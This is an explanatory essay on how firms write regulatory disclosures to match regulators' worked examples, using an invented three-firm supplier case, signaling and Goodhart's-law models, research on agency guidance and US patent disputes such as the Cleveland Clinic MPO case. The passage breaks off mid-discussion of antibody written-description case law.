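# How firms write disclosures to match regulators' worked examples, and what this means for AI safety documents

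## Worked examples, safe harbors and what drafting to them means

Regulators often publish examples alongside their rules to show firms what compliance looks like. A tax authority works out what an imaginary taxpayer owes, or a banking regulator prints a sample notice that banks could send to customers. Firms and their lawyers read these examples closely. When a firm writes a disclosure, meaning a document that informs a regulator or the public about its risks and practices, it has a reason to make its text resemble the example, whether or not the firm resembles the company in the example. This problem comes up in patent applications, company reports and privacy notices, and more recently in the safety documents that AI developers publish, some of them under legal duties such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026.

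### One paragraph, three firms

An invented case helps to fix the terms. Suppose a regulator requires every manufacturer to describe how it manages serious risks from its suppliers. Along with the requirement, the regulator publishes a short account of an imaginary manufacturer that scores its suppliers and filed this paragraph:

> We score each critical supplier every quarter on its finances and delivery record. When a score falls below our threshold, we approve a second source within 90 days.

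The regulator adds a note that the sample paragraph meets the requirement. Three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, then file nearly the same two sentences. Alder has scored its suppliers every quarter for years. Birch had never done so, but its managers read the sample, thought it sensible and set up a scoring system before they filed. Cedar doesn't score its suppliers, and its lawyer just pasted the paragraph in.

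The regulator in this story has published a *worked example*, which describes a real or invented case and states how the rule applies to it. A *template* is anything published that a firm can follow when writing a disclosure, including worked examples and bare lists of headings. If the regulator had instead issued a page of fixed wording and tick boxes for every manufacturer to use, that would be a *standard form*, which is meant to produce identical wording across firms.

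A *safe harbor* is a regulator's promise that certain conduct is enough to comply. For example, the regulator might announce that a manufacturer complies if it scores its critical suppliers quarterly and approves a second source within 90 days of a bad score. A manufacturer that scores its suppliers once a year would not break the law by doing so, but it would lack that assurance. Cedar's filing reads just like Alder's, but the promise would not protect Cedar because it doesn't do the scoring.

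Some regulators promise firms that following a worked example counts as compliance. Under CFPB's *§ 1022.2 Examples* (2023), part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules on credit reporting, a firm that complies with an example complies with the rules, "to the extent applicable". The examples are not exclusive, and each one illustrates only the issue its own paragraph describes, so a firm can't use an example about one duty to show that it has met another.

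*Boilerplate* is wording so general that many firms could use it unchanged, such as "we depend on our suppliers and their failure could harm our business". Its opposite is *specificity*, the degree to which a passage states facts that are true of this firm and not of others. The sample paragraph looks specific because it includes a schedule and a deadline. It may be specific in Alder's filing, but in Cedar's the same schedule and deadline describe nothing real, so a reader who looks for bad disclosures by looking for vague ones will miss it.

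### Would the text change if the facts changed?

*Drafting to the template* means choosing the words of a disclosure because they match the template rather than because they describe the firm's own facts. People easily confuse this with copying, which concerns only where the words came from, and with misdescription, which concerns only whether they are true. The test for drafting to the template is whether the firm's text would have been different if its facts had been different.

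Alder's staff may have copied the regulator's sentences because they described what Alder does and copying them saved time. If someone at Alder would correct "every quarter" when the company moved to scoring its suppliers twice a year, then Alder has done nothing worse than copy. But if nobody at Alder checked the sentences, and the legal department would have filed the sample whatever the purchasing department was doing, then Alder drafted to the template and its disclosure is true only by luck.

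Birch is unusual because it took its practice from the template and then described that practice. Its text follows its facts if it would have written something else had the scoring system collapsed before the filing date. The regulator may well be pleased with Birch, since regulators often publish examples to change what firms do. Cedar fails the test because its facts are different but its text is the same.

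Boilerplate usually fails the test as well. "We depend on our suppliers" would still be true after almost any change in how a manufacturer deals with them. A disclosure that fails the test can be true, but readers learn little about the firm from it.

Nobody can run the test on a single filing, because the three identical paragraphs came from three quite different situations and nothing in the text distinguishes them. Matching wording is weak evidence even across many filings, as a made-up example shows. If 100 manufacturers file, 70 of them might really score their suppliers. Copying is convenient for everyone, so 80 percent of the firms that score suppliers use the sample wording, as do 90 percent of those that don't. That gives 56 true copies and 27 false ones. A copied paragraph then has about a 33 percent chance of being false, barely more than the 30 percent for a firm chosen at random.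 If only 20 percent of the truthful firms copied, the chance would rise to about 66 percent. How much weight identical text deserves therefore depends on how honest firms usually write, which someone has to find out separately. Different wording doesn't prove much either, since Cedar's lawyer could have rephrased the sample in ten minutes.

Better evidence comes from outside the text, such as a later filing made after the firm is known to have changed its practice, or records of who checked the paragraph and what they checked it against.

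### Rules, standards and the job that examples do

Regulators could avoid some of this by publishing no examples. The difference between rules and standards, the two basic ways of writing a legal command, helps explain why they publish them anyway. "Approve a second source for any supplier that provides more than 20 percent of your parts" is a rule, while "Manage supplier risk responsibly" is a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the legal economist Kaplow (2012) distinguishes the two by when the detail is supplied. The lawmaker supplies the detail of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a judge or official supplies the detail of a standard afterwards, when deciding a case. He treats the fineness of the detail as a separate question.

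The timing determines who bears the costs. Kaplow (1992) observed in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. But rules can fit individual cases badly. The 20 percent rule covers a screw supplier that any manufacturer could replace in a week, but misses the maker of the one chip the product depends on.

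In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver illustrated the same tension with rules on when commercial pilots must stop flying. A ban on flying after one's sixtieth birthday is clear, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" comes closer to the purpose, but people will interpret it differently. A set of tables combining factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight might sort pilots accurately, but would be hard to use. Diver called the three qualities at stake transparency (words with settled meanings), accessibility (ease of applying them) and congruence (fit with the purpose), and he doubted that any wording could maximize all three. He was also skeptical of adding a list of factors to the vague version, because a list adds little clarity when nobody knows what each factor means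 or how much it weighs.

Unlike a list, a worked example puts the factors together in one situation and gives the result. Diver also suggested measuring a rule by giving hypothetical cases to its intended audience and counting how often their answers agreed with the rulemaker's. A worked example is much like one of those cases with the answer included, and it takes the regulator far less work than a complete set of tables. Regulators can add one to a standard to settle a case in advance, or to a rule to show what an unfamiliar term covers.

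*How Agencies Communicate* (Morse and Osofsky, 2018) recounts how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used examples to explain a tax rule under pressure in December 2017. On December 20 Congress capped the federal deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000, starting on January 1. Taxpayers queued at municipal offices to pay their 2018 property taxes early and deduct them under the old law. On December 27 the IRS announced that they could not deduct a prepayment of taxes that had not been "assessed" before 2018, a term most of them did not understand. Two examples clarified it. In the first, the taxpayer had already received a property tax bill and could deduct the payment. In the second, the state had not yet assessed the tax, so no bill had come and the taxpayer could not deduct the payment. Local governments and newspapers could then focus on when each jurisdiction assessed its taxes.

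In *Use examples*, the US government's plain-language guide recommends good examples as a substitute for long explanations. Examples also help officials, since two inspectors in different cities are more likely to treat similar firms alike if both have read the same decided case.

### Do examples make law, or only illustrate it?

If a firm follows an example and an official later objects, the outcome depends heavily on the example's legal weight, and American courts differ on what that is. Morse and Osofsky (2018), in *Regulating by Example*, proposed that examples in regulations make law and that, by default, their content carries the same weight as the rest of the regulation. They argue partly that regulated parties naturally treat examples as law, and many practicing lawyers told them of reading the examples first in new guidance. They also argue that an agency that can make law through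 concrete cases can improve the content of its rules.

If worked examples have equal footing with the rest of a regulation, readers need a way to interpret them. One approach is to read them as common-law judges read precedents, treating each example as a set of facts with a decision attached. The reader asks which facts mattered to the decision and whether the new case shares them, then checks the answer against the text and purpose of the wider regulation.

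Lawyers already argue that a client's case differs from a regulator's worked example, just as they routinely distinguish court precedents. In a tax dispute over advertising, the Justice Department (1985) filed a brief answering a taxpayer that said its advertisements were "materially different" from those in Example 7 of a Treasury regulation. The taxpayer advertised prescription drugs, and it relied on the Food and Drug Administration's close control over what such advertisements contain. It also argued that Example 7 did not apply to it and that the regulation was invalid.

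In *Misled by Example*, Collins (2023) replied to Morse and Osofsky that examples merely clarify the substantive part of a regulation, so courts should defer to them only where that part is unclear. He would bring them under *Auer* deference, the doctrine by which American courts give weight to an agency's reading of its own rules. Tax officials were once even more cautious about their published rulings, which resemble worked examples in that they apply the law to particular facts. The Bureau of Internal Revenue, the predecessor of the IRS, warned its officers not to decide a case merely because it resembled a published ruling. This was because the Bureau could not always publish all the facts behind a ruling, so nobody could be sure that a new case was the same.

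The two sides disagree when an example conflicts with the rule. Suppose the supplier regulation plainly requires manufacturers to name their critical suppliers, but the sample paragraph names none. In Collins's view, the rule is clear, so the sample can't excuse a firm that leaves the names out. In Morse and Osofsky's view, the sample has equal standing, so a court has to reconcile the two, perhaps by concluding that the sample addressed only the description of the scoring system. Collins's position is simpler to apply but harder on a firm that relied in good faith on the regulator's sample.

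Neither view helps Cedar. If the sample is read by analogy, it shows only that those two sentences are enough for a manufacturer that scores its suppliers, and the scoring is one of the facts the decision depends on. Cedar must still describe its own practice if the sample is read as an illustration.

### Guidance that does not bind

Morse, Osofsky and Collins all write about examples in the text of final regulations. Many sample paragraphs appear instead in what American lawyers call guidance, meaning the bulletins, letters and answers to common questions in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. An agency normally has to give public notice and take comments before it makes a binding regulation. It can issue guidance without these steps because guidance is not supposed to bind anyone. Formally, a firm is free to ignore a sample that appears only in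 guidance.

For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo interviewed 135 people across eight fields of regulation about whether firms feel free to depart from guidance. The interviews took place between September 2016 and July 2017. About a quarter of the interviewees worked in agencies, nearly half in industry, and most of the rest in campaign groups and unions. He found that firms often face overwhelming practical pressure to follow guidance, though not everywhere, and he traced the pressure to four features of the regulatory system.

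Needing a regulator's approval in advance is one reason firms do what it wants. A former senior official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Parrillo that to get a drug to market, a company should find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". A company that asks to run its studies differently may be told that it can, but that this "will be a review issue", which means it will learn whether the studies count only after paying for them. Delay matters as much as refusal. Under the Clean Air Act, carmakers can't ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, while a paper mill that applies on time to renew its permit can use the old one until the new one arrives. According to a former senior EPA official, the mill can push back against the agency in a way that carmakers won't.

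Banks feel the pressure because they have a long relationship with their examiners, who visit repeatedly. There are so many rules that a bank will always be breaking one of them, so it wants to build goodwill with examiners in advance. One interviewee estimated that a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonizing the regulator, but one worth $100 million might. The staff who deal with agencies are also often reluctant to argue with them. A lawyer who had worked at the FDA said that regulatory affairs staff see guidance as "the law", whatever counsel tells them. The last source of pressure is fear of enforcement. A hospital that could lose its place in Medicare, the federal health insurance program, can't risk testing its legal argument, even if it might win.

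Firms give guidance much less attention where these features are weak. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no approval power comparable to the FDA's, and it has so few inspectors that, by a common estimate, it visits the average employer once every seventy years. John Newquist, who worked there for 29 years, said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all".

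Officials often refuse to let firms depart from guidance, and critics have long suspected them of using it to make binding law without formal rulemaking. Parrillo mostly disagrees and attributes the refusals to pressure to treat firms alike. A firm that wins an exception gains an advantage over its competitors, who complain and ask for the same treatment, while journalists and members of Congress suspect favoritism. An agency could answer these complaints by publishing its reasons for every exception and applying them to later, similar cases, but many agencies lack the staff time.

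Parrillo found his interviewees by referral, starting from contacts at a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, so his study is good evidence of how the pressure works but not of how common it is. His interviewees also disagreed. Several thought companies' fear of retaliation by the FDA was overblown, though a firm that wrongly fears retaliation will still follow guidance.

The gap is larger for disclosures, because the people Parrillo interviewed talked mainly about what firms do, such as how they design a drug trial or organize a bank's internal checks, and much less about how firms word a document. A drug company can't satisfy guidance on trial design by pasting in a paragraph, because the FDA will want the data. If it gives in to the pressure, it changes its practice, as Birch did. The supplier regulator receives only two sentences from each firm, so Cedar, which is under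 the same pressure as Birch, can relieve it without ever scoring a supplier.

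## Why a published example invites imitation

Cedar filed the regulator's sample paragraph without scoring a single supplier. The argument that publishing examples encourages this has four premises:

1. The official who reviews a filing sees the text and can't cheaply see the facts behind it.
2. The worked example shows firms which text will pass.
3. Matching that text costs a firm less than changing its practice.
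4. A firm that departs from the example takes a risk.

If all four hold, firms with good practices and firms with bad ones will file much the same text, so readers will learn less about a firm from its filing after the example is published.

Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose 200 manufacturers file and half of them are careful, meaning that they really do score their suppliers and approve second sources. Before publication, each firm has to work out for itself what to write. Ninety of the 100 careful firms describe a scoring schedule and a deadline, and so do 20 of the 100 careless ones, which make them up. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a firm with this passage is careful:

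P(careful | passage) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

After the regulator publishes its sample, 95 of the careful firms and 85 of the careless ones write the passage. The probability that a firm writing it is careful is now 95 / 180, or 0.53, compared with the 0.50 a reader would assume without opening the filing. Careful firms were 4.5 times as likely as careless ones to write the passage before publication, and are now only 1.1 times as likely. The regulator could previously find 80 careless firms to visit by looking for filings without the passage, but now it can find only 15 that way.

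### What happened when tailored writing became cheap

The premise about cost comes from the economics of signaling. In Spence's 1973 model, an action reveals a hidden quality if it takes less effort or expense for people who have the quality than for people who don't. Writing used to work like this in some job markets. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for short contracts by sending a price and a written proposal. Before large language models spread, employers valued a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job as much as a $26 price cut, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted who would complete the job successfully. It stopped predicting this after the models spread.

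Job posts had always listed the points applicants should address, but a close match to the post remained a useful signal until producing one took almost no effort. A worked example gives firms both the knowledge of what to write and text they can adapt with little effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's launch of a tool that wrote tailored cover letters at one click. The link between tailoring and callbacks from employers weakened by 52 percent overall, by about 70 percent for letters written with the tool and about 36 percent for letters written without it. Employers could not directly see who had used the tool, and they seem to have given less weight to tailoring in everyone's letters. Alder could suffer in the same way, since a reader who suspects Cedar's paragraph has to suspect Alder's identical one. These studies are about hiring,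 not regulation, but they test quite directly whether text becomes less informative when it is easier to produce.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, give the general version. People differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how cheaply they can go beyond it. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, their behavior reveals more about the second and less about the first. In a companion model, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write what the reader observes as

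x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, β is the weight the reader gives to x, γ is the person's own talent for gaming, and m is how easy x is to manipulate in general. Publishing a sample paragraph raises m. If every firm had the same γ, a reader could simply subtract the inflation. Because firms differ, a good filing might come from a firm with careful buyers or from one with a skilled lawyer.

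### Where the premises can fail

Regulators can also inspect firms instead of relying on their filings. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that US nursing homes raised staffing to impress inspectors, adding about ten hours of nurses' work on the peak day and cutting back almost immediately afterwards. Even so, patients who stayed in homes with above-median ratings from these inspections were 0.8 percentage points less likely to die within 90 days, a reduction of about 5 percent. So even an inspection that firms can game may distinguish good firms from bad ones better than their paperwork does. But inspections are expensive, and a regulator that could afford to visit every firm would have little need for the filings.

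The regulator could also publish an example that states only the principle, such as that a manufacturer complies if it "watches its critical suppliers and acts promptly". Cedar's lawyer would then have no schedule or deadline to copy, but could still write "we watch our critical suppliers and act promptly". Every other firm could write the same sentence, and readers would then learn nothing from it. Firms also wouldn't learn from the example what counts as prompt action. Hiding or varying the criteria would make copying harder, but it would also leave firms less certain about how to comply.

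Liability for false statements is a more serious objection to the claim that copying is cheap. Suppose a scoring system would cost Cedar $200,000 a year and the penalty for a false filing is $5 million. With a 2 percent chance of discovery, lying has an expected cost of $100,000, so it is still cheaper than scoring. At 5 percent, the expected cost rises to $250,000, and Cedar would do better to start scoring or leave the paragraph out. Only firms whose text is false face the penalty, which creates the difference in cost that Spence's model needs. Frankel and Kartik point out that, under the standard form of that condition, manipulation need not destroy any information.

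Liability for a false statement works only if someone can prove the statement is false. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of self-reporting by nursing homes, called false reporting "a strong possibility" but had no direct evidence of it. Cedar's promise to approve a second source within 90 days is hard to disprove until a supplier's score falls, and Cedar has no supplier scores. Firms can also avoid liability by using wording too general to be false, as they do in securities filings.

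Finally, reviewers may dislike copied text, which would make matching the example the risky choice. In the Freelancer data, Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51 percent among employers who had hired before and by 28.5 percent among those who hadn't. Employers also gave more weight to workers' past records when choosing whom to contact. A regulator that has promised to treat following an example as compliance, as the CFPB has, is less free to react this way. And a firm that worries about appearing to copy can have the sample reworded at almost no cost.

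A reviewer can commit in advance to giving the text less weight. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this improves accuracy because a smaller reward leads to less gaming. In their illustration, a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to the latest data settles on a weight of 0.7, but would do better to commit to 0.6. That commitment is hard to keep because the data will then seem reliable enough to justify a weight above 0.6.

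The risk of departing from the example probably matters most for careful firms. Cedar has no practice to describe and would copy the example anyway. Alder could write something more revealing, perhaps that it scores its chip makers monthly and doesn't score its screw makers at all. But if it expects that description to bring questions from the reviewer, it will file the sample text instead.

### When firms learn from the example

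Publication can also increase the number of careful firms, which the argument so far treats as fixed. Birch, for example, read the sample, saw a good idea and set up a scoring system. If many firms were careless because they didn't know what to do, publication will make some of them careful. Suppose 60 of the 100 do what Birch did, and careful and careless firms still write the passage at rates of 95 and 85 percent respectively.

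| | Before publication | After, no firm learns | After, 60 firms learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Careful firms with the passage | 90 | 95 | 152 |
| Careless firms with the passage | 20 | 85 | 34 |
| Chance that a firm with the passage is careful | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Careless firms without the passage | 80 | 15 | 6 |

The probability is back at 0.82, but this time because 80 percent of all manufacturers are careful. Reading the passage adds only two percentage points to that, so it still barely helps a reader tell careful firms from careless ones. However, 60 more firms now manage their suppliers properly.

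Whether this is a good trade depends on what share of the firms without the passage the regulator visits. Suppose it visits half of them, and every careless firm it visits reforms. Before publication, the visits reform 40 firms and leave 60 careless. After publication with learning, they reform only 3 firms but leave just 37 careless. If the regulator visited every firm without the passage, not publishing would be better, leaving 20 careless firms instead of 34. The break-even point is at about 81 percent of those firms. Few regulators visit close to that share, so learning on this scale would normally justify publishing the example.

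The closest evidence on whether learning on this scale is realistic comes from students. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied a Brazilian school exam, the ENEM, as federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times. Students from private schools, who had better access to test preparation, pulled further ahead of the rest. Even so, the correlations between scores and staying in college or graduating rose by roughly 10 to 30 percent. Students had improved across a wide range of skills, and private students tended to gain most in the skills that best predicted success in college.

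This is strong evidence against the claim that preparing for an assessment must make it less informative, but it applies only partly to disclosures. A student who has seen last year's exam still has to answer this year's questions, while a firm with a sample paragraph has both the question and the answer. The firm is much like the students of a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

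### Effort that moves from the practice to the paperwork

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding one task can harm work on another. Its leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out.

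In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking. The school can measure only the first, and it pays a bonus, α, for each unit of it. The teacher does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, but does less of it if drilling takes up time and energy. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little extra effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost function, measures how much higher-order teaching each extra unit of drill displaces. If drill is worth 1, higher-order teaching is worth 4 and each unit of drill displaces a quarter of a unit of higher-order teaching, then α = 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. The school should pay no bonus, even though drill is useful and measurable. If each unit of drill instead adds a quarter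 of a unit of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 2. Noisy scores and the teacher's dislike of risk both bring the best bonus closer to zero.

The supplier regulator measures the filing but not how well Alder manages its suppliers. If the same three people do both jobs, spending a week perfecting the filing leaves them no time that week to visit suppliers. But if they have to collect the scores to write the filing, the paperwork may help them manage suppliers. Pasting in two sentences takes almost no time from other work, so the model applies better to long disclosures that take staff months to prepare.

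Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the US government began publishing report cards on nursing homes, scores improved on the aspects of care the cards covered and got worse on those they left out. Lu found no sign that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they shifted effort toward the care that was reported. Lu (2023) told the US Senate that disclosure can lead to this kind of "teaching to the test" but also motivates nursing homes to provide better care.

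### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Imitation of published examples is related to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

Goodhart's law covers any measure that people have a reason to push up, whether or not anyone has published an example. In the supplier case, the passage was already a target before publication, because the regulator was using it to decide whom to visit. It still worked fairly well, since careless firms didn't know quite what to write. If the argument about examples is right, the passage should become less informative when an example is published. That further loss should be smaller where inspection is cheap or the penalty for lying is credible, which can be checked. The popular version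 of Goodhart's law, by contrast, has no exceptions and is hard to reconcile with the Brazilian exam.

### Telling instruction from imitation

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish between two ways people respond to a decision rule. They are gaming the rule if their assessment changes but the underlying fact doesn't, and improving if both change. Writing a paragraph about a supply chain doesn't make it safer, but a rule that assesses such paragraphs can still lead to improvement. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a symptom can do this if changing the cause along with the symptom is easier than faking the symptom alone. If the regulator asked for every supplier's score in each of the last eight quarters, some firms might find it easier to run a scoring system than to invent a consistent set of numbers.

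Many models include an assumption about how much effort manipulating takes compared with improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), for example, lets people manipulate, improve or do nothing, and assumes that improving takes at least as much effort as manipulating. Someone has to check whether that holds for a real example.

Testing whether the passage still predicts which firms have supplier failures can't show whether firms learned from the example or only copied it. In the table, a careful firm is 1.1 times as likely as a careless one to write the passage after publication, whether 60 firms learned from the example or none did. The total number of careful firms does differ, so a better test is to measure how often manufacturers score suppliers and approve second sources before and after publication, and compare the change with that at similar manufacturers that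 the example didn't reach. A regulator could create that comparison by publishing the example for one industry a year before the others.

If supplier failures stay level, firms may have copied only the words, or they may have adopted quarterly scoring and found that it doesn't help. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) treats the second case as an opportunity, because a decision-maker can learn which features affect outcomes by watching what happens when people change them. To do this, the regulator needs purchasing records as well as failure counts. It also needs records from well after the filing date, because a real change can be temporary. The inspected nursing homes did add nurses, but nursing hours were back to normal the day after the inspection ended.

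## Patent claims that match the patent office's examples

The letters between a patent applicant and the US patent office are public records, so anyone can see in detail how applicants use the office's examples. In two well-documented disputes, a patent owner relied on one of the office's worked examples, and an appeals court refused to follow the example.

A patent claim is a numbered sentence at the end of a patent that defines what the owner can stop other people from doing. The rest of the text, called the specification, describes the invention. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reads the application and sends the applicant a letter, called an office action, allowing the claims or giving reasons for rejecting them. The applicant can respond to a rejection by arguing against it or rewording the claims. Competitors usually take no part in this, but if the owner later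 sues one of them for infringement, it can argue that the office should never have granted the patent. Courts presume that a granted patent is valid, but they decide questions of law for themselves, including eligibility, which is whether the claim covers the kind of thing that can be patented.

A patent claim defines a legal right, whereas Cedar's paragraph reported on a firm's practice, so an applicant may properly choose words that ask for a narrower right. What the inventor found or made corresponds to the firm's facts in Cedar's case. The concern is that an applicant will present the same discovery in words the office has already approved.

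### The Cleveland Clinic and the invented disease

*Cleveland Clinic Foundation v. True Health Diagnostics LLC* (2019), an opinion of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, concerns a protein called myeloperoxidase (MPO). The Clinic discovered that people with coronary artery disease have higher blood levels of MPO. The discovery was useful because many heart problems occur in people whose usual risk factors, such as cholesterol, look fairly normal.

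The Clinic's original patent claimed a method of assessing someone's risk of heart disease by comparing their MPO level with that of people without the disease. American courts don't allow patents on laws of nature. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), a judge asks whether a claim is directed to a natural law and, if so, whether it adds anything inventive. The link between MPO and heart disease exists in nature, and the Clinic had not invented the laboratory methods for measuring the protein. The trial court ruled against the patent on February 23, 2016, and the Federal Circuit upheld that ruling on June 16, 2017, according to the law firm Finnegan's case summary, *The Cleveland Clinic Foundation v. True Health Diagnostics LLC* (2017).

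Between those two rulings, in May 2016, the USPTO published Example 29, a set of seven sample claims. It concerned an imaginary protein, JUL-1, which occurs in people with an imaginary autoimmune disease, julitis. Claim 1 covered taking a plasma sample and using an antibody to detect JUL-1 in it, and the office marked it eligible. Claim 2 added the step of "diagnosing the patient with julitis" when the protein was present, and the office marked it ineligible, so readers could see that the diagnosis step was the one to leave out.

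The Clinic also had new applications that descended from the risk patent and had materially the same specification. An examiner rejected one as ineligible. Zuhn (2017), in *District Court Finds Method of Detecting Claim to Be Directed to Patent*, recounts that the Clinic replied that its claim was closer to claim 1 of Example 29 than to claim 2, because it covered detecting a protein and not diagnosing a disease. The examiner withdrew the rejection. The Clinic had also argued its case under the *Mayo* test, but the examiner cited Example 29 approvingly when allowing the claim, according to *How Courts Treat USPTO Subject Matter Eligibility Guidelines*, an article by lawyers at Sterne Kessler.

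| | Earlier risk patent | Later detection patent | Example 29, claim 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "assessing a test subject's risk" | "detecting elevated MPO mass in a patient sample" | "detecting JUL-1 in a patient" |
| Sample | Blood, serum, plasma or certain blood cells | Plasma from a patient "having atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease" | Plasma from "a human patient" |
| Test | Any method | "contacting said plasma sample with anti-MPO antibodies and detecting binding" | "contacting the plasma sample with an anti-JUL-1 antibody and detecting binding" |
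| Comparison | People without the disease | "the general population or apparently healthy subjects" | None |
| Stated conclusion | The level indicates the person's risk | None | None |

The later claim no longer mentioned risk. It was also narrower, since its wording didn't cover laboratories that tested serum or measured MPO without antibodies. But the discovery and the laboratory techniques were the same, and the specification mentioned that commercial kits for measuring MPO with antibodies were available. The later claim's wording also covered only samples from people who already had heart disease, although the discovery was valuable mainly for finding people at risk of it.

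The Clinic appears to have written its claim to match the example, but the record doesn't quite prove it. The Clinic certainly used the example to defend the claim, but only after the examiner had rejected the application. There are also a limited number of ways to describe an antibody test, so the matching words could have come from the example or from ordinary laboratory language.

The Clinic couldn't have copied Example 29 completely. Laboratories already knew how to detect MPO in blood with antibodies, so a claim to that alone would have failed the separate requirement that an invention be new. The Clinic needed the words about elevated levels and heart disease to claim anything new, but in August 2017 Judge Leonie Brinkema held that those words distinguished the claim from the example, because they made the method useful only for observing the natural link between MPO and the disease.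 Zuhn reports that she warned that accepting the Clinic's argument would let "artful drafters" turn any diagnostic patent into a laboratory method patent.

The Federal Circuit agreed in April 2019 that the difference between assessing risk and detecting elevated levels was "overly superficial". It also rejected the example itself. In *Ariosa v. Sequenom* (2015), the court had struck down a claim to detecting a fetus's DNA in its mother's blood, and it found claim 1 of Example 29 "strikingly similar" to that claim. Both claims used conventional techniques to detect something whose presence in the blood was the only new discovery. To the extent that the Clinic's claims resembled the example, the court said it had to follow *Ariosa* instead. The trial judge had found that the Clinic's claim did not match the example, but under the appeals court's ruling a match wouldn't have helped. The opinion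 is non-precedential, so it doesn't bind the court in later cases, although *Ariosa* does.

The Clinic's success with the examiner doesn't perfectly fit the argument about published examples, which assumes that the reviewer can't easily see the facts behind the text. This examiner had the specification, which openly described the techniques as standard. But the office had told its examiners that a claim of this kind was eligible even when the techniques were conventional, so resemblance to the example was a good reason to allow the claim. Matching an example's text can therefore help even when the reviewer can see the facts, if the reviewer has instructions to treat similar text alike.

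### The draftsman's art

The Federal Circuit rejected the Clinic's rewording, citing the Supreme Court's warning in *Parker v. Flook* (1978) that eligibility should not depend on "the draftsman's art". *Flook* concerned a method for updating alarm limits during a chemical process. The only new part of the method was a mathematical formula, and nobody can patent a formula. The applicant argued that the last step, adjusting the alarm limit to the number the formula produced, made the method patentable. The Court answered that a competent draftsman could attach a step like that to almost any formula.

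The Court repeated the warning in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice's patents covered the use of a third party to reduce the risk that one side of a financial trade fails to pay. Some claims described the method, and others described a computer system set up to carry it out. The Court held that the method was an abstract idea and that the computer claims added nothing of substance. It reasoned that otherwise an applicant could patent any principle of the physical or social sciences by describing a computer configured to apply it.

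The warning is hard to apply because all claim writing is draftsmanship, and rewording can change a claim's substance. For example, if an applicant narrows a claim from every use of a chemical to one new treatment, competitors can use the chemical for anything else. One way to tell real narrowing from relabeling is to ask what the applicant gave up. The Clinic gave up some samples and tests but kept the standard antibody test on plasma.

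That is only a partial answer, and the court's reasoning did not depend on it. Even a very narrow claim fails under *Mayo* if it combines a natural law with conventional steps. Some patent lawyers think this reasoning excludes too much. In a comment on Zuhn's article, Paul Cole argued that the Clinic had claimed things people do in a laboratory, such as taking a sample and making an antibody bind to a protein in a test tube, none of which happens in nature. If Cole is right, the later claim did describe a patentable process, and its likeness to the example was not misleading. The dispute is then more about what the law should allow people to patent than about the Clinic's choice of words.

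### An antibody example that courts kept repeating

The other dispute concerned the rule that a patent's written description must be detailed enough to show that the inventor really had the invention. The rule is awkward for antibodies, proteins that bind to a particular target called an antigen. Many different antibodies may bind to the same antigen, and an inventor who has made a few may want to claim all of them.

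In training materials first published in 2000, the USPTO gave its examiners an example about an imaginary antigen X. The office would accept a claim to any antibody that could bind to X, even though the claim defined the antibody only by what it did. The office reasoned that scientists already understood the general structure of antibodies and the technology for making them was mature. In effect, applicants could claim the antibodies by describing the antigen.

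The Federal Circuit's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2017) traces how the antibody example spread through the case law. In *Enzo Biochem v. Gen-Probe* (2002), a case about genetic probes for bacteria, the court mentioned the example, but its decision didn't depend on it, so the remark did not bind later courts.

In *Noelle v. Lederman* (2004), the inventor wanted his antibody claims to get the filing date of an earlier application. He argued that he had described the antibody well enough by naming the antigen it bound to. Citing *Enzo*, the court said that an applicant who has disclosed a "fully characterized antigen" can claim an antibody by its binding to that antigen. But Noelle lost because his earlier application did not disclose the structure of either the antibody or the antigen. The court had now stated the office's test in an antibody case, and again it did not rely on the test to uphold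 a claim.

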